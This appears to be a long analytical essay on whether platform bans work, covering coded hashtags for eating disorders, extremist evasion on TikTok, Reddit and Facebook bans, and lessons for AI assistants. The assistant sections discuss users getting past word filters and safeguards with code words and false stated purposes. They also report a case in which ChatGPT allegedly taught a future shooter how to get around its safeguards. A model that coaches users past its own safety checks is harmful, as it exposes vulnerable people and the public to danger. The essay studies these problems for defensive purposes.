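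The full title of the press release adds that banning words "Makes It Worse", and its text says the new spellings drove up participation by as much as 30 per cent. The study's design cannot support that causal claim.

The main difficulty is that the researchers had no comparison group. To know what the ban did, they would have needed a similar set of tags that Instagram left alone over the same years. Instagram was also growing fast, so a post from 2014 had a larger potential audience than one from 2011. Variants that spread after the ban would tend to be on later posts, so Instagram's growth may explain some of their extra likes.

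Averages can also rise because people leave. Suppose a tag has 100 posts, half from casual users, whose posts get ten likes each, and half from committed users, whose posts get 16. The average is 13. If a ban puts off the casual users while the committed ones carry on under a new spelling, posts with that spelling will average 16 likes, a 23 per cent increase that falls within the range the researchers reported. Yet nobody has become more engaged, and total likes have fallen from 1,300 to 800. These numbers are invented, but the communities around the variants were often smaller than the originals. The same reasoning applies to the darker content. The people who follow a tag through several misspellings may well be the most unwell, in which case the ban would have concentrated their posts under the new spellings without making anyone sicker.

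The count of variants needs some care because it includes existing words that nobody had to invent to get around a filter. In BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*, the examples from the 99 variants of #anorexia include the ordinary adjective and its French equivalent.

The researchers' claims were more careful than the headline. They denied making any causal claim about the self-harm content, and BuzzFeed News noted that they had not attributed the rise in likes and comments to the ban. They did conclude that Instagram had been "mostly ineffective" against pro-eating-disorder expression as a whole, which seems fair if the aim was to eliminate it. They suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to sources of help on the results page.

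TikTok tried much the same measure in June 2025, when it blocked search results for #skinnytok. The company told Michigan Public (2025) that the tag had "become linked to unhealthy weight loss content". It now sends people who search for the tag to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders. The Independent reported that almost half a million videos carried the tag by then, and it still found similar videos easily after the ban. Marie Claire's *TikTok Banned SkinnyTok* includes a journalist's account of searching for the same misspelling three times. She got weight-loss videos, then a page of products to buy, then a message headed "You are more than your weight". One person's searches are thin evidence, but TikTok's help message evidently did not always depend on the exact spelling, which is an improvement on 2012.

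### Posts without a tag

A search ban can affect only posts that people might find by searching for a tag. To find other posts, Gerrard opened new accounts on Instagram and Tumblr and avoided hashtag searches. Instagram still allowed searches for people, so she looked for eating-disorder terms in account names and biographies. She found 96 accounts, 74 of them public, and coded 1,612 of their posts by hand. Only 561 had a hashtag. On Tumblr, she followed topics related to eating disorders and took 20 posts from each of 50 blogs that the service recommended. Of those 1,000 posts, 218 had a tag. Across both services, 70 per cent of the posts had no hashtag.

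Gerrard attributes the untagged posts largely to moderation, since users who know that companies watch hashtags can stop using them. Her figures give some reason to doubt this. Tumblr showed a help message but blocked no searches, yet its users tagged fewer posts than Instagram's did. She also has no count from before 2012, and she searched in ways that would lead her to untagged posts. Many people leave photographs untagged for no particular reason. Her work does establish that a company or researcher who collects posts by hashtag will miss a great deal of this material.

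The users had other ways to recognise one another. Many listed their current and target weights in their profiles, using abbreviations that are just as common on fitness accounts. A moderator would have to work out whether the target was dangerous, and not everyone with an eating disorder is trying to reach a dangerous weight. Many profiles carried a phrase such as "not pro-anything". Gerrard calls these phrases "disclaimers of denial" and thinks users address them partly to an imagined moderator, though some may also be true. In the feeds she read, some posts encouraged illness, some supported recovery, and others did neither. She doubts that systematic policing of such communities is wise.

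She also offers the best argument for the search ban. Members of these communities don't need to search, because the people they follow and the service's recommendations supply new posts, but a curious teenager who has just heard a word does. On this view the ban exists to protect newcomers, so it could fail completely with members and still be worth having. Its success depends on how many newcomers gave up after an empty results page, which neither Gerrard nor Chancellor measured.

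Codes have since become even harder to catch with a list of words. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. A platform bans a term and users misspell it. The platform bans the misspelling, and users adopt an ordinary word that has a harmless meaning everywhere else. The platform can't block that word without blocking everyone who uses it normally. In short videos, the message may not be in the text at all. One of the paper's examples combines a picture of an empty bowl, a slow song about wanting a perfect body, the word "breakfast" on the screen and an ambiguous hashtag, each harmless by itself.

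One team proposes a collection of labelled videos that people in recovery and clinicians would keep up to date together. People in recovery know the current references, and clinicians can judge the risk. The idea is sensible, but so far the team has only a smaller set of TikTok videos covering one year and a prototype of the system for adding to it.

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) gives one of the few figures for how common deliberate coding is. Its researchers examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from the recommendation feeds of teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video apps, and found coded terms in the titles, captions, speech or on-screen text of at least 11 per cent. The true share is probably higher, since annotators can count only the codes they recognise. Still, many of the other videos presumably needed no code, either because moderators had missed them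 or because they broke no clear rule. *Digital mental health and hidden support*, a smaller study of self-injury communities on TikTok, found coded hashtags in use and no platform warning on any of the posts it analysed.

### Twitter, TikTok and Reddit compared

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of eating disorders, dieting and body image on three services with different approaches to moderation. It found the worst communities on the least restricted service, the opposite of what we would expect if restrictions on words made these communities worse.

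| Service | Approach | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | Lenient; searches for pro-anorexia terms still worked in March 2023 | 2.6 million posts by 557,000 users | October 2022 to March 2023 |
| TikTok | Blocked some searches and sent users to mental health resources | 14,816 videos by 6,612 users, with 562,856 comments | December 2016 to April 2023 |
| Reddit | Banned pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018; users moderate the remaining forums | 178,272 posts and 218,139 comments from 46 forums | January 2019 to November 2023 |

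The researchers mapped which hashtags appeared together. On TikTok, tags about eating disorders were close to tags about recovery and body positivity. On Twitter, tags that glorified anorexia formed a dense cluster with tags about self-harm and suicide. They also mapped who reposted whom on Twitter. Four of the ten largest groups promoted eating disorders, and their members mostly reposted one another. By the study's count, those four groups had about 85,000 users and produced just over a million of the 2.6 million posts. A fifth group discussed eating disorders mainly to attack the other four.

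On Reddit, forums about eating disorders had many links to forums about fitness, dieting and mental health. But on both Reddit and Twitter, people in these communities posted about sadness and fear, and the replies were warmer. So even the pro-anorexia groups on Twitter gave their members some comfort, which helps explain why people stay in them.

Lerman and colleagues conclude that effective moderation reduces the harm. Their results fit that conclusion, but three services are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their rules. The researchers gathered posts from Twitter and TikTok by searching for terms that included the best-known pro-anorexia tags. TikTok was restricting some of those terms, so harmful videos may have been less common there or just harder to collect. On Reddit they chose which forums to study, and their data began after the company had removed the worst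 ones. They could not map communities on TikTok because they had not collected data on who interacted with whom. The finding about isolated groups therefore rests on Twitter and Reddit, and it compares reposts between users on Twitter with mentions between forums on Reddit. The TikTok analysis also used only the videos' written descriptions, a serious limitation because so much of the meaning there is in the picture and sound.

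The comparison also cannot rule out that users restricted by Instagram, TikTok and Reddit moved to Twitter because it was lenient. If they did, some of the harm on Twitter would be a side effect of moderation elsewhere. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the simple claim that bans make things worse.

The TikTok data also suggest that people posting about recovery use coded tags, not only people promoting eating disorders. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, covers the 612 hashtags that appeared at least 30 times in the TikTok sample. The researchers classed ten as attempts to evade moderation, and all ten fell within the cluster of tags about recovery. Videos with the five most common evasion tags, which made up about 70 per cent of all uses of the ten, often contained advice on getting better and accounts of what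 people had lost to the illness. One of the other five tags, which appeared on 39 videos, led to a good deal of dark humour and glorification of eating disorders.

This is probably because TikTok had also blocked searches for a plain recovery hashtag, so people who wanted to talk about getting better had to misspell the word too. The researchers sometimes treat the evasion tags as a warning sign, partly because their software found more fear and sadness in the descriptions. But one description that it classed as fearful was about recovery. Its writer was trying to stop weighing their food and found it "very scary". The classification of the tags is also debatable, since one of the ten is simply the Polish word for anorexia.

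A recovery label doesn't make a video safe, however. *Blurring the Boundaries* sampled TikTok posts with recovery labels and found that half had features that could reinforce a disorder, such as romantic images of starvation or a focus on measurements. Bickham and colleagues did not review every video, and a quick look might miss such details. The spelling of a hashtag, whether coded or correct, is therefore a poor guide to what a post contains.

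### Supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda on TikTok

Propagandists for violent religious movements use codes for a different reason than members of eating-disorder communities, who may be content to find one another. The propagandists want strangers to see their work. In *The TikTok Caliphate*, Karo, Divon and Hallinan (2026) studied how supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda get their videos seen on TikTok, which bans violent extremism. They opened an anonymous account, searched in English and Arabic for people, events and symbols connected with the two movements, and followed TikTok's recommendations to find more. They saved more than 300 videos between January and July 2024, according to a summary of the paper.

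The researchers sorted the methods of evasion into five types. Supporters altered recordings or gave them misleading labels, put propaganda inside jokes about popular culture, blurred sensitive images, used emoji as symbols, and made videos that began innocently and revealed their message later. Only the emoji resemble the coded hashtags on Instagram, and banning them would also block posts by ordinary Muslims, who use many of the same emoji and religious phrases. The researchers had to search for those too, and then judge each video in context.

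The sample contains only videos that had survived long enough for the researchers to find them, so it shows which methods can work but not how often TikTok catches them or how common such videos are. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *As platforms pull back moderation, Islamic State contents grows in reach* (2026) suggests that the effort a company makes may matter more than any new trick. It says that engagement with content linked to Islamic State rose as platforms cut their moderation teams, although the group had not changed its methods of evasion. This is a correlation reported by an organisation that campaigns against extremism, but it fits the comparison of Twitter, TikTok and Reddit better than it fits the idea that users will always outwit a moderator.

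### Spelling and meaning on an assistant

An operator that protects an assistant with a list of forbidden words will have a worse version of Instagram's problem. On Instagram, a misspelt tag was a new tag that was useful only once other people had learned it. A language model usually understands a misspelling at once, so if the list misses it, the model can answer as though the user had spelled the word correctly. The list will also block innocent requests, as Midjourney's ban on the word "cervix" did.

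Operators can do better by having a language model check the meaning of a request, and there is some evidence on how well that works. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised each in seven ways, including misspellings, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases and code words. They applied each disguise at five strengths, changing about 10 to 50 per cent of the sentence and starting with the most important words, which produced 700 statements. Seven language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, then judged whether the statements contained misinformation and, in a separate task, tried to restore the original words.

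Misspelling hardly helped statements escape detection. GPT-4o-mini, the model the researchers describe in most detail, still flagged more than 80 per cent of the statements at the strongest level of unfamiliar misspelling. Only one of the seven models became significantly worse at restoring the words as such misspellings increased. Code words worked much better. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results for each disguise to estimate the point at which half the statements would escape detection. For GPT-4o-mini, this took an average of 2.7 code words, compared with 4.4 paraphrased words.

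The two tasks gave different results for code words. When a sentence contained a single code word, GPT-4o-mini restored the original word only 40 per cent of the time, but it usually still recognised the statement as misinformation. It presumably relied on the rest of the sentence, which a filter based on a list of words does not consider.

The general pattern in these results probably carries over to requests about self-harm or extremism, though the exact numbers probably don't. False statements about vaccines and masks are well known, and a model can recognise one from a few words. The researchers also made up the disguises themselves. A model's training data may include a code that a real community has used for years, but not one from last month. The GPT-4o models date from 2024, and newer models are far more capable, so a current one may catch more than these figures suggest.

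The study also uses the linguist Herbert Clark's distinction between the people a speaker addresses and the bystanders who overhear, which helps explain how an assistant differs from a platform. On TikTok, other users are the addressees and the moderation software is a bystander. A good code is clear to users and opaque to the software, but if it becomes too obscure, users can't follow it either. On an assistant, the model is the addressee, so a user who disguises a question too well for the model to understand will not get a useful answer. The TikTok arrangement recurs only where a separate, weaker filter screens messages before they reach the model, because a disguised question can then get past the filter and still make sense to the model. Operators can narrow that gap by using a filter that understands language about as well as the model does.

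Even a model that interprets the words correctly has to infer why someone is using them. Someone who is starving herself can claim to be a nurse when she asks about the effects of fasting, or present the request as part of a story. The closest parallel on the platforms is the phrase "not pro-anything" in an Instagram profile, which might be sincere or might be meant for the moderators. If an operator ignores every stated purpose, its chatbot will refuse real nurses and novelists, but if it accepts them all, anyone can get past the safeguard by lying. This part of the comparison is an inference, because the studies of coded language tested disguised words, not disguised motives. However, researchers have bypassed assistants' safeguards on self-harm topics in published tests.

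Evading an assistant's rules also takes fewer people. A hashtag variant survived on Instagram because enough users adopted it, and Chancellor and colleagues could count variants because the posts were public. Wording that gets past an assistant has to work for only one person in one conversation. People do share successful prompts, but they don't need a community to keep them in use. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to tell how much evasion there is, but the operator has the conversations and can change the model's behaviour for every user at once.

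Users abandoned Instagram's banned tags, so anyone counting only those tags would have thought the problem was nearly over. Similarly, a chatbot user who finds that mentioning an illness brings a refusal or a helpline number may leave the illness out next time. The assistant then sees what looks like an ordinary question about calories and answers it without knowing about the illness, which should have changed the answer. Fewer flagged conversations could mean that fewer people are in danger, or that more of them have learned what not to mention. An operator could find out by randomly varying the assistant's replies within safe limits and comparing what people ask next. This would provide the comparison group that the Instagram research lacked.

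None of these studies examined a search ban on a high-control group that recruits through courses or Bible classes. Such a group would probably have little need for codes in public, since its invitations already use ordinary words. Its private vocabulary matters more later, when, for example, a mother pastes into an assistant a message from her son full of terms she has never seen. She needs the assistant to recognise the group's language and explain it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a study of how language models can detect coded wording on TikTok and Bluesky, cautions that such wording is not evidence of bad intent, since vulnerable people also use it to protect themselves. Its method classifies how a writer has hidden a meaning and leaves the judgement of intent to context and, where appropriate, to human reviewers. An assistant that refused to answer the mother because of the unfamiliar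 terms would be making the mistake TikTok made when it blocked the recovery tag.

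## What bans achieve on the service that imposes them

A search ban leaves accounts, posts and friendships in place, so Instagram's users could carry on once they settled on a new spelling. Deleting a post still lets its author write another for the same readers. When a platform closes a whole forum, the members lose their meeting place and everything they stored there, such as guides, in-jokes and old arguments, and strangers stop finding it through search results and recommendations. The members can rebuild it, but only if enough of them move to the same new place at about the same time.

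Researchers have tested the effects of bans by Reddit, Facebook and Twitter, and most of the bans worked on the service that imposed them. The effect was strongest on newcomers and casual followers and weakest on committed members. The evidence comes almost entirely from studies of hate groups and violent extremists, not religious high-control groups.

### Reddit's bans of 2015 and 2020

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers that ridiculed photographs of overweight people. In August it closed r/CoonTown, a violently racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments from that year to trace what members of both forums did next.

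To count hate speech, the researchers used a program that compared the words in each forum with a random sample from across Reddit and picked the 100 most distinctive. These included slurs, but also the forums' own names and words such as "IQ" and "cellulite" that most people use innocently. Two raters read ten examples of each word in context and kept only the words that people mostly used hatefully, with a third rater to break ties. That left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

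The researchers also had to estimate what the members would have done without a ban. For each person who had posted at least five times in a banned forum, they found a similar user from neighbouring forums that Reddit had left open. They matched people on account age, the score other users had given their comments, and how many posts they had written that year before the ban. They then compared how the two groups changed, which removes any trend that affected both. This mattered in 2015 because moderators shut more than 2,000 forums that July in protest at the sacking of a Reddit employee.

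| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/CoonTown |
|---|---|---|
| Members followed | 22,211 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting (matched users) | 21.2% (10.5%) | 19.3% (15.7%) |
| Deleted their account (matched users) | 12.0% (11.2%) | 21.3% (13.4%) |
| Extra hate words per 10,000 words, hand-checked list | 13 before, 1 after | 40 before, 8 after |
| Extra words per 10,000 words, full list of 100 | 70 before, 13 after | 117 before, 48 after |

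"Extra" here means above the rate among the matched users. On the hand-checked lists, the excess fell by 91 and 81 per cent, the basis for the paper's headline figure of at least 80 per cent. On the full list, the fall for r/CoonTown was only 59 per cent. That list includes terms such as "IQ" that racists use in argument, so some members may have stopped using slurs while still making racist arguments.

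Neither list could detect new vocabulary, because the program took its words from posts written before the first ban. If members had switched to coded terms, as Instagram's users did, the count would have fallen without any change in what they meant. The matching is also imperfect, since two people with equally old accounts and similar scores may differ a good deal in how hateful they are. The researchers followed accounts rather than people, so anyone who left and came back under a new name counts as a departure.

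The fall also doesn't show that members changed their views. The count before the ban seems to cover everything they wrote on Reddit, including their posts in the two forums that were later banned. Someone who used slurs only in r/CoonTown and was polite in a forum about video games would be counted as using fewer slurs after the ban, even if their views and their behavior in the other forum stayed the same.

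The rest of the study also suggests that Reddit's readers met less hatred because the places for it had gone and nobody managed to establish new ones on the site. The researchers identified 1,201 forums where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting after the ban, and 275 for r/CoonTown. They found no significant rise in hate words attributable to the ban, among either the arrivals or the people already there. Former members also set up replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but within weeks these had died out or Reddit had closed them.

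A larger test came in June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) studied 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular of these forums. Of these members, 15.6 per cent stopped using Reddit, compared with about 2 per cent of a group drawn from large forums that stayed open. Those who remained became less toxic (roughly, less rude or abusive) by only 4.1 per cent on average. About one in twenty became more than 70 per cent more toxic, though most of them did not post more or attract more replies than before.

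A fall of 4 per cent is much smaller than one of 80 per cent, but the two studies probably measured different things. Cima and colleagues collected what members wrote in the rest of Reddit before and after the ban, so their result is better evidence of how people behave outside the closed forums. They also scored toxicity in general, while the earlier study counted the vocabulary of two particular forums. The results suggest that a ban is much better at removing a place for hatred than at making its members more civil. It may also drive out the most toxic members, since the team's first paper on the 2020 ban, *The Great Ban* (2024), found that the people who left had been the most toxic group.

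### Newcomers and existing members

Reddit can also quarantine a forum, hiding it behind a warning instead of closing it. In *Quarantined!*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) examined the quarantines of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, in September 2018 and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in June 2019. They took six months of posts from either side of each date and projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the quarantine. They then checked the results against 100 similar forums for each case.

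The number of people posting for the first time fell by 79.5 per cent in r/TheRedPill and 58 per cent in r/The_Donald. Existing members used misogynistic or racist words at the same rate as before. Total posting halved in r/TheRedPill. It rose slightly in r/The_Donald, but chance and the general trend on Reddit could explain the rise.

Reddit hoped a quarantine would stop people from stumbling on offensive material and push members to behave better. It did the first but not the second, and Reddit closed r/The_Donald a year later. There was no sign that the warning drew people to either forum, which had been a reasonable fear. Later research on r/The_Donald, including *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), covered both the quarantine and the restrictions that followed. According to Cima and colleagues' summary of that work, activity and toxicity fell, but members became more polarised and shared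 news that was less accurate.

For a group that recruits, the loss of newcomers is the most important result, but it has some weaknesses as evidence. The researchers counted only people who posted, so they don't know how many strangers kept reading. They also couldn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of removal from search. Many of the similar forums lost newcomers too, though less sharply. The researchers think the quarantines probably caused some of that loss, since those forums shared many members with the quarantined ones, but a general decline on Reddit would look much the same.

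### Removing leaders and suspending supporters

High-control groups usually have leaders, so Facebook's experience may be a closer guide than Reddit's. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six operations in which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta does not share the data on individual users, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

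They measured the effect on the audience, meaning people who had recently seen more than four of the removed members' posts or had interacted with them directly. The operations took place at different times, so they could compare audiences already affected with those not yet affected. The timing depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, not on how the audience was behaving. The sample contained 26,359 people.

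Before the removals, people in the organisation's audience saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, as counted by Facebook's classifier. Afterwards they saw nearly half a post fewer a day, a drop of roughly a tenth. They also saw fewer hateful posts from other sources, so they were not simply finding substitutes. People with the least contact with the organisation cut back on hateful material. The quarter who had viewed its members most saw and wrote more of it for a while, but this backlash reversed within two months. Tracking only loyal supporters for the first few weeks would therefore have made the removals look like a failure.

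Facebook's approach removed the organisers and left the audience alone. For a high-control group, that would work better than closing every connected account, because ordinary members may need help themselves. A backlash could, however, do more harm in such a group, though nobody has measured this. The angriest followers of a hate organisation spent some weeks reading worse posts, whereas a spiritual leader's closest followers might respond to a ban by moving in with the group or handing over their savings.

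Of the movements in this research, Islamic State has the most in common with a religious high-control group. Twitter said it suspended an average of 40,000 accounts a month for supporting Islamic State between mid-February and mid-July 2016. In *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated*, Conway and Lakhani monitored 722 openly supportive accounts between February and April 2017. Twitter suspended 455 of them, or 63 per cent, within three months. It closed others before the researchers could record them, so they estimate the true suspension rate was probably above 90 per cent. An earlier team monitored 20,000 such accounts from September 2014 to January 2015, of which Twitter suspended only 3.4 per cent.

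These figures measure Twitter's effort. Better evidence of an effect comes from a comparison with 451 accounts that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban and al-Shabaab. Twitter suspended more than 30 per cent of the Islamic State accounts within two days of their creation, but fewer than 1 per cent of the others. The accounts supporting other groups gained 13 times as many followers. The second sample was not representative, and the two sets of supporters may have differed in other ways. Still, an account suspended within two days has little time to gain followers. *Disrupting Daesh*, the peer-reviewed version (Conway, Khawaja and colleagues, 2018), calls the pattern "differential disruption". The gap in suspensions suggests that Twitter could have acted against the other groups much sooner if it had made them a priority.

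Islamic State's supporters tried to avoid bans by locking their accounts, keeping Twitter's default picture and choosing random letters as names, according to *Daesh Twitter and the Social Media Ecosystem*. These precautions must also have hidden them from possible recruits. Many moved to Telegram, where fewer strangers would come across them.

### From hate forums to high-control groups

For years, researchers studied bans mostly on Reddit, because that was where they could get data. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compiles records of 25 moderation measures on Reddit from 2015 to 2023, mainly ones that earlier studies had examined. They include action against Trump supporters, a left-wing forum, an "incel" forum for men who resent women for rejecting them, and QAnon followers. Platforms have since restricted access to their data, so an equivalent study of, for example,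 a meditation group on Instagram is unlikely soon.

The difference in subject is important because a hate forum operates in public. People go there to post, so closing it stops the activity itself. The recruiters whom witnesses described in Victoria used Instagram and YouTube only to meet people, then taught and pressured them in private. Closing their public channels would probably reduce the number of recruits, as the quarantines did. It would do little for people already in the classes, and the leader might tell them it was persecution.

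The studies of Reddit, Facebook and Twitter are encouraging if a platform wants to keep strangers away from a group, but much less so if it wants to help existing members. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* and concluded that no measure works equally well across users, outcomes and settings.

### What remains of a ban on an assistant

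Nearly all the benefits on platforms came from breaking links between people. Newcomers stopped finding the forum, and audiences lost the organisers who had supplied them with hateful posts. Thomas and Wahedi expect their findings to apply best to networks where people form communities. An assistant has no such communities, so its operator is left with only the account ban.

Losing an account is also a milder penalty on a chatbot than on a social network. An Islamic State supporter who returned to Twitter had to find followers again. Someone who opens a second account with a chatbot loses little beyond some stored conversations, because the model answers a new user about as well as an old one.

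Bans make more sense against organised operations, whose accounts are linked to one another. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI October 2025 Threat Intelligence Report Disrupts 40+ Malicious AI Networks* (2025). They included state-linked groups, cybercriminals and covert propagandists, who mostly added AI to methods they already used. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports later bans on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had closed a cluster of accounts from Russia that promoted a fake think tank. Its report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), says the campaign seems to have reached few people. Closing a cluster at once resembles what Facebook did to hate organisations.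 But a count of closed networks doesn't show how many operators came back.

These cases provide little evidence about recruiters for extremist or high-control groups. Such recruiters may use assistants without appearing in the cases, since OpenAI chooses which ones to publish and presumably looks hardest for governments and criminals. The nearest parallel is the scammers described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less obviously foreign. A recruiter who wants to befriend a lonely stranger needs much the same help. However, a scammer has to invent an identity and ask the victim for money, which gives investigators something to look for, while a recruiter may ask ChatGPT only to write a friendly invitation to a Bible class.

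### Tumbler Ridge and referral to the police

The best-documented ban on a dangerous individual has no known connection with a cult or religious movement. In June 2025 OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account after detecting activity related to gun violence. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at a nearby school. She then killed herself.

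OpenAI had considered going to the police in 2025. About a dozen employees debated it, according to Fortune (2026), but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, as the force confirms in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

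The ban did not keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter off ChatGPT, because she had a second account that got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI found that account only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). By closing the first account without telling anyone, the company may have learned less about her than if it had left it open and watched it.

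OpenAI changed its referral rules and said in a letter, quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police "if it were discovered today". On 30 October 2026 it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. The announcement gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Without knowing how many accounts staff reviewed or what the police found, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). It already publishes exact numbers on other subjects, such as its 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for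 child exploitation in the first half of 2026 (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*).

Under the changes announced in October, ChatGPT will also give every user less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously if a user's recent chats contain warning signs. Unlike a ban, the first limit still applies if someone opens a second account, but it also restricts historians and anyone studying the Columbine fandom. The second limit is more selective, but a new account has no recent chats to check.

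The courts may decide what else OpenAI should have done. 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a lawyer's column in the Korean press, reports seven lawsuits from victims and families in April, 30 more in September, and one from the government of British Columbia. OpenAI accepts that it closed the account and did not tell the police. The plaintiffs say that its safety team recommended a report and that executives chose only to close the account, while the company denies that a particular executive took part in the decision. Nobody has proved that a report would have prevented the killings. The column also notes that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may face more liability than one that never looks, which would give companies a reason not to look.

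The plaintiffs also blame the model's replies, which they say reinforced her violent thinking. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that a journalist obtained some of the conversations and found that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI has refused to give the province her chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). If the plaintiffs are right about the replies, closing her account dealt with only part of the problem, because the same model went on answering everyone else.

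Referring users to the police would address only a small part of the harm done by high-control groups and self-harm communities. Someone planning an attack for Islamic State might meet the threshold, but a recruiter drafting a message to turn a student against her parents would not, because nobody is in physical danger and the message may be legal. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI previously steered people who wanted to hurt themselves towards help and reserved police reports for threats to others. That seems sensible, since a police visit could frighten someone out of mentioning self-harm again. The hardest cases would come from networks such as 764, because a victim's conversation might appear to be only about self-harm.

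OpenAI could make its account bans easier to judge by publishing how many banned users it later finds under another account, and how long it takes to find them. Researchers could watch Twitter's suspensions from outside because the accounts were public, but only the operator of an assistant has the records.

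## Where banned groups and refused users go

When Reddit closes a forum, its members can carry on together somewhere else, and Reddit's own data will not show it. Similarly, a chatbot's operator can see that a user has stopped asking a question, but not whether another chatbot answered it. Researchers use the term "displacement" for the movement of people or activity after a restriction, and they have tracked several banned communities that moved to other sites. Most of these communities shrank, and the people who remained were unusually committed and in some cases grew more hostile. No one seems to have tracked people refused by a chatbot in the same way.

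### Four measures of displacement

People who say a ban "just moves the problem" could mean how many people move, how active they are afterwards, how extreme they become, or how many newcomers the new place attracts. These can change in opposite directions.

Suppose a forum has 900 casual members and 100 committed ones. The casual members each write two posts a month, and 2 per cent of those posts are hostile. The committed members each write 20, and 10 per cent are hostile. Together they write 3,800 posts a month, an average of 3.8 per member, and 236 of the posts are hostile. The platform then closes the forum, and the only members who move to a new site are 60 of the committed ones. Each now writes 15 posts a month, and 14 per cent of those are hostile.

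The new site has 900 posts a month, of which 126 are hostile, so both totals have fallen sharply. But posts per person have risen from 3.8 to 15, and hostile posts per person from about 0.2 to 2.1. These averages rose mainly because the casual members didn't move to the new site. Each of the 60 people who did writes less than before, and 2.1 hostile posts a month is hardly more than the two they each wrote on the old forum. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly think the ban had enraged people.

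Whether such a ban did any good depends on how the forum caused harm. If strangers were reading the posts and joining in, the fall in the totals matters most. If the danger was that a few members would encourage one another to commit violence, 60 committed people with no moderates among them could be more dangerous than the original thousand.

### Two forums that left Reddit

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) measured all four quantities for two communities that set up their own websites. r/The_Donald moved in February 2020, after Reddit stopped most of the community's members from posting. r/Incels moved in November 2017, when Reddit banned it. The study used more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

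They fitted one straight line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it, which helps separate the effect of the move from an existing trend. They left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when old members registering under new names would have looked like newcomers. The first three rows of the table show the values of the two lines on the date of the move, and the other rows cover the whole 120 days.

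| | r/The_Donald and its new site | r/Incels and its new site |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers a day | 215, then 137 | 225, then 10 |
| Active members a day | 7,600, then 2,800 | 960, then 180 |
| Posts a day | 26,700, then 12,200 | 4,800, then 2,200 |
| People who posted in 120 days | 80,002, then 38,510 | 18,088, then 2,270 |
| Posts in 120 days | 2.95 million, then 2.67 million | 358,000, then 411,000 |
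| Posts per person in 120 days | 37, then 73 | 20, then 181 |

Both communities lost at least half of their active members, and the incel site attracted almost nobody new. Posting more than halved at first, which is the result the researchers stress, but then recovered. Over the full 120 days, the members of The_Donald wrote only about a tenth less than before, and the far smaller group of incels wrote more. The protests after police killed George Floyd in May 2020 probably explain much of The_Donald's recovery, since the upward turn disappears if the researchers leave out the weeks that followed. r/Incels had been growing fast on Reddit, so posting on its new site was still well below the earlier trend.

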